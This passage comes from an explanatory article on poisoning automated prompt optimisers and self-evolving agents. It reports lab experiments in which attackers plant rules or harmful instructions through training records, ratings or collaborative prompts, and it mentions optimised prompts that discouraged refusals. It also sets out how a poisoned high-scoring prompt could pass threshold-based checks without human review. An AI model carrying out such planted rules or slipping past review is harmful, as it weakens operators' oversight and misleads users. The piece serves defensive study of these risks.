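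The same attack failed on spreadsheet editing, which is more like an agent's work. The attacker wanted the model to write an extra phrase in one cell, but it did so in none of the 120 tagged test tasks. SkillOpt's instructions discouraged it from saving details such as cell addresses, and its limit on the number of edits per step could also remove the attacker's rule. When the researchers relaxed the first restriction, the rule survived in one of three runs, and the model then followed it in 32 of 40 tagged tasks. Neither restriction was meant as a security measure. The two sets of tasks also used different settings, so the failure doesn't show that agents are harder to poison than question-answering systems.

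Related systems have shown the same weakness. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems that learn skills from work records. When an attacker supplied a tenth of the records, harmful instructions entered the saved skills in 546 of 600 trials on one system and 369 of 600 on the other, though no agent carried the instructions out. *CPInj* (Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that several parties improve together, and found that one dishonest party out of three could cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on medical questions from 72% to 17%.

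These are all laboratory results, and there seems to be no public report of anyone attacking a working product this way. The nearest real case was an accident in which a software bug mislabelled a contract and led Wahi's optimiser to delete the tax rules from its prompt. An attack might go unreported, though, because an operator who sees a score rise has little reason to look for one.

### Who checks the new prompt

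Some published designs let a new prompt go into use without a person reading it. *Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a guide on OpenAI's website, describes a loop in which people or a language model rate an agent's work and software rewrites the agent's prompt. Once the combined score passes a threshold, such as 0.8, the new version replaces the old one. The software alerts engineers if no version reaches the threshold after a set number of attempts, so a poisoned prompt with a high score would not trigger an alert.

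The agent in the guide's example summarises documents for drug regulators. Its score combines four measures: whether the summary keeps the chemical names, its length, its similarity to the source and a language model's rating. Someone who corrupted only one of these would have less influence than if the optimiser used that measure alone. None of them tests whether the agent has become less safe, which is understandable for a summariser but would be a serious gap for an agent that could send email or make payments.

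OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer*, the documentation for a tool that accepts ratings, written criticism and automatic scores, advises people to test and read every optimised prompt before using it. OpenAI gives this advice because a new prompt can do worse on some inputs, but following it would also have caught the most harmful prompts in the GPT-4.1 experiment, which openly discouraged refusals. It would be less reliable against a rule that looks as harmless as the one in the spreadsheet test. To judge that rule, a reviewer would need to know who supplied the training examples behind it.
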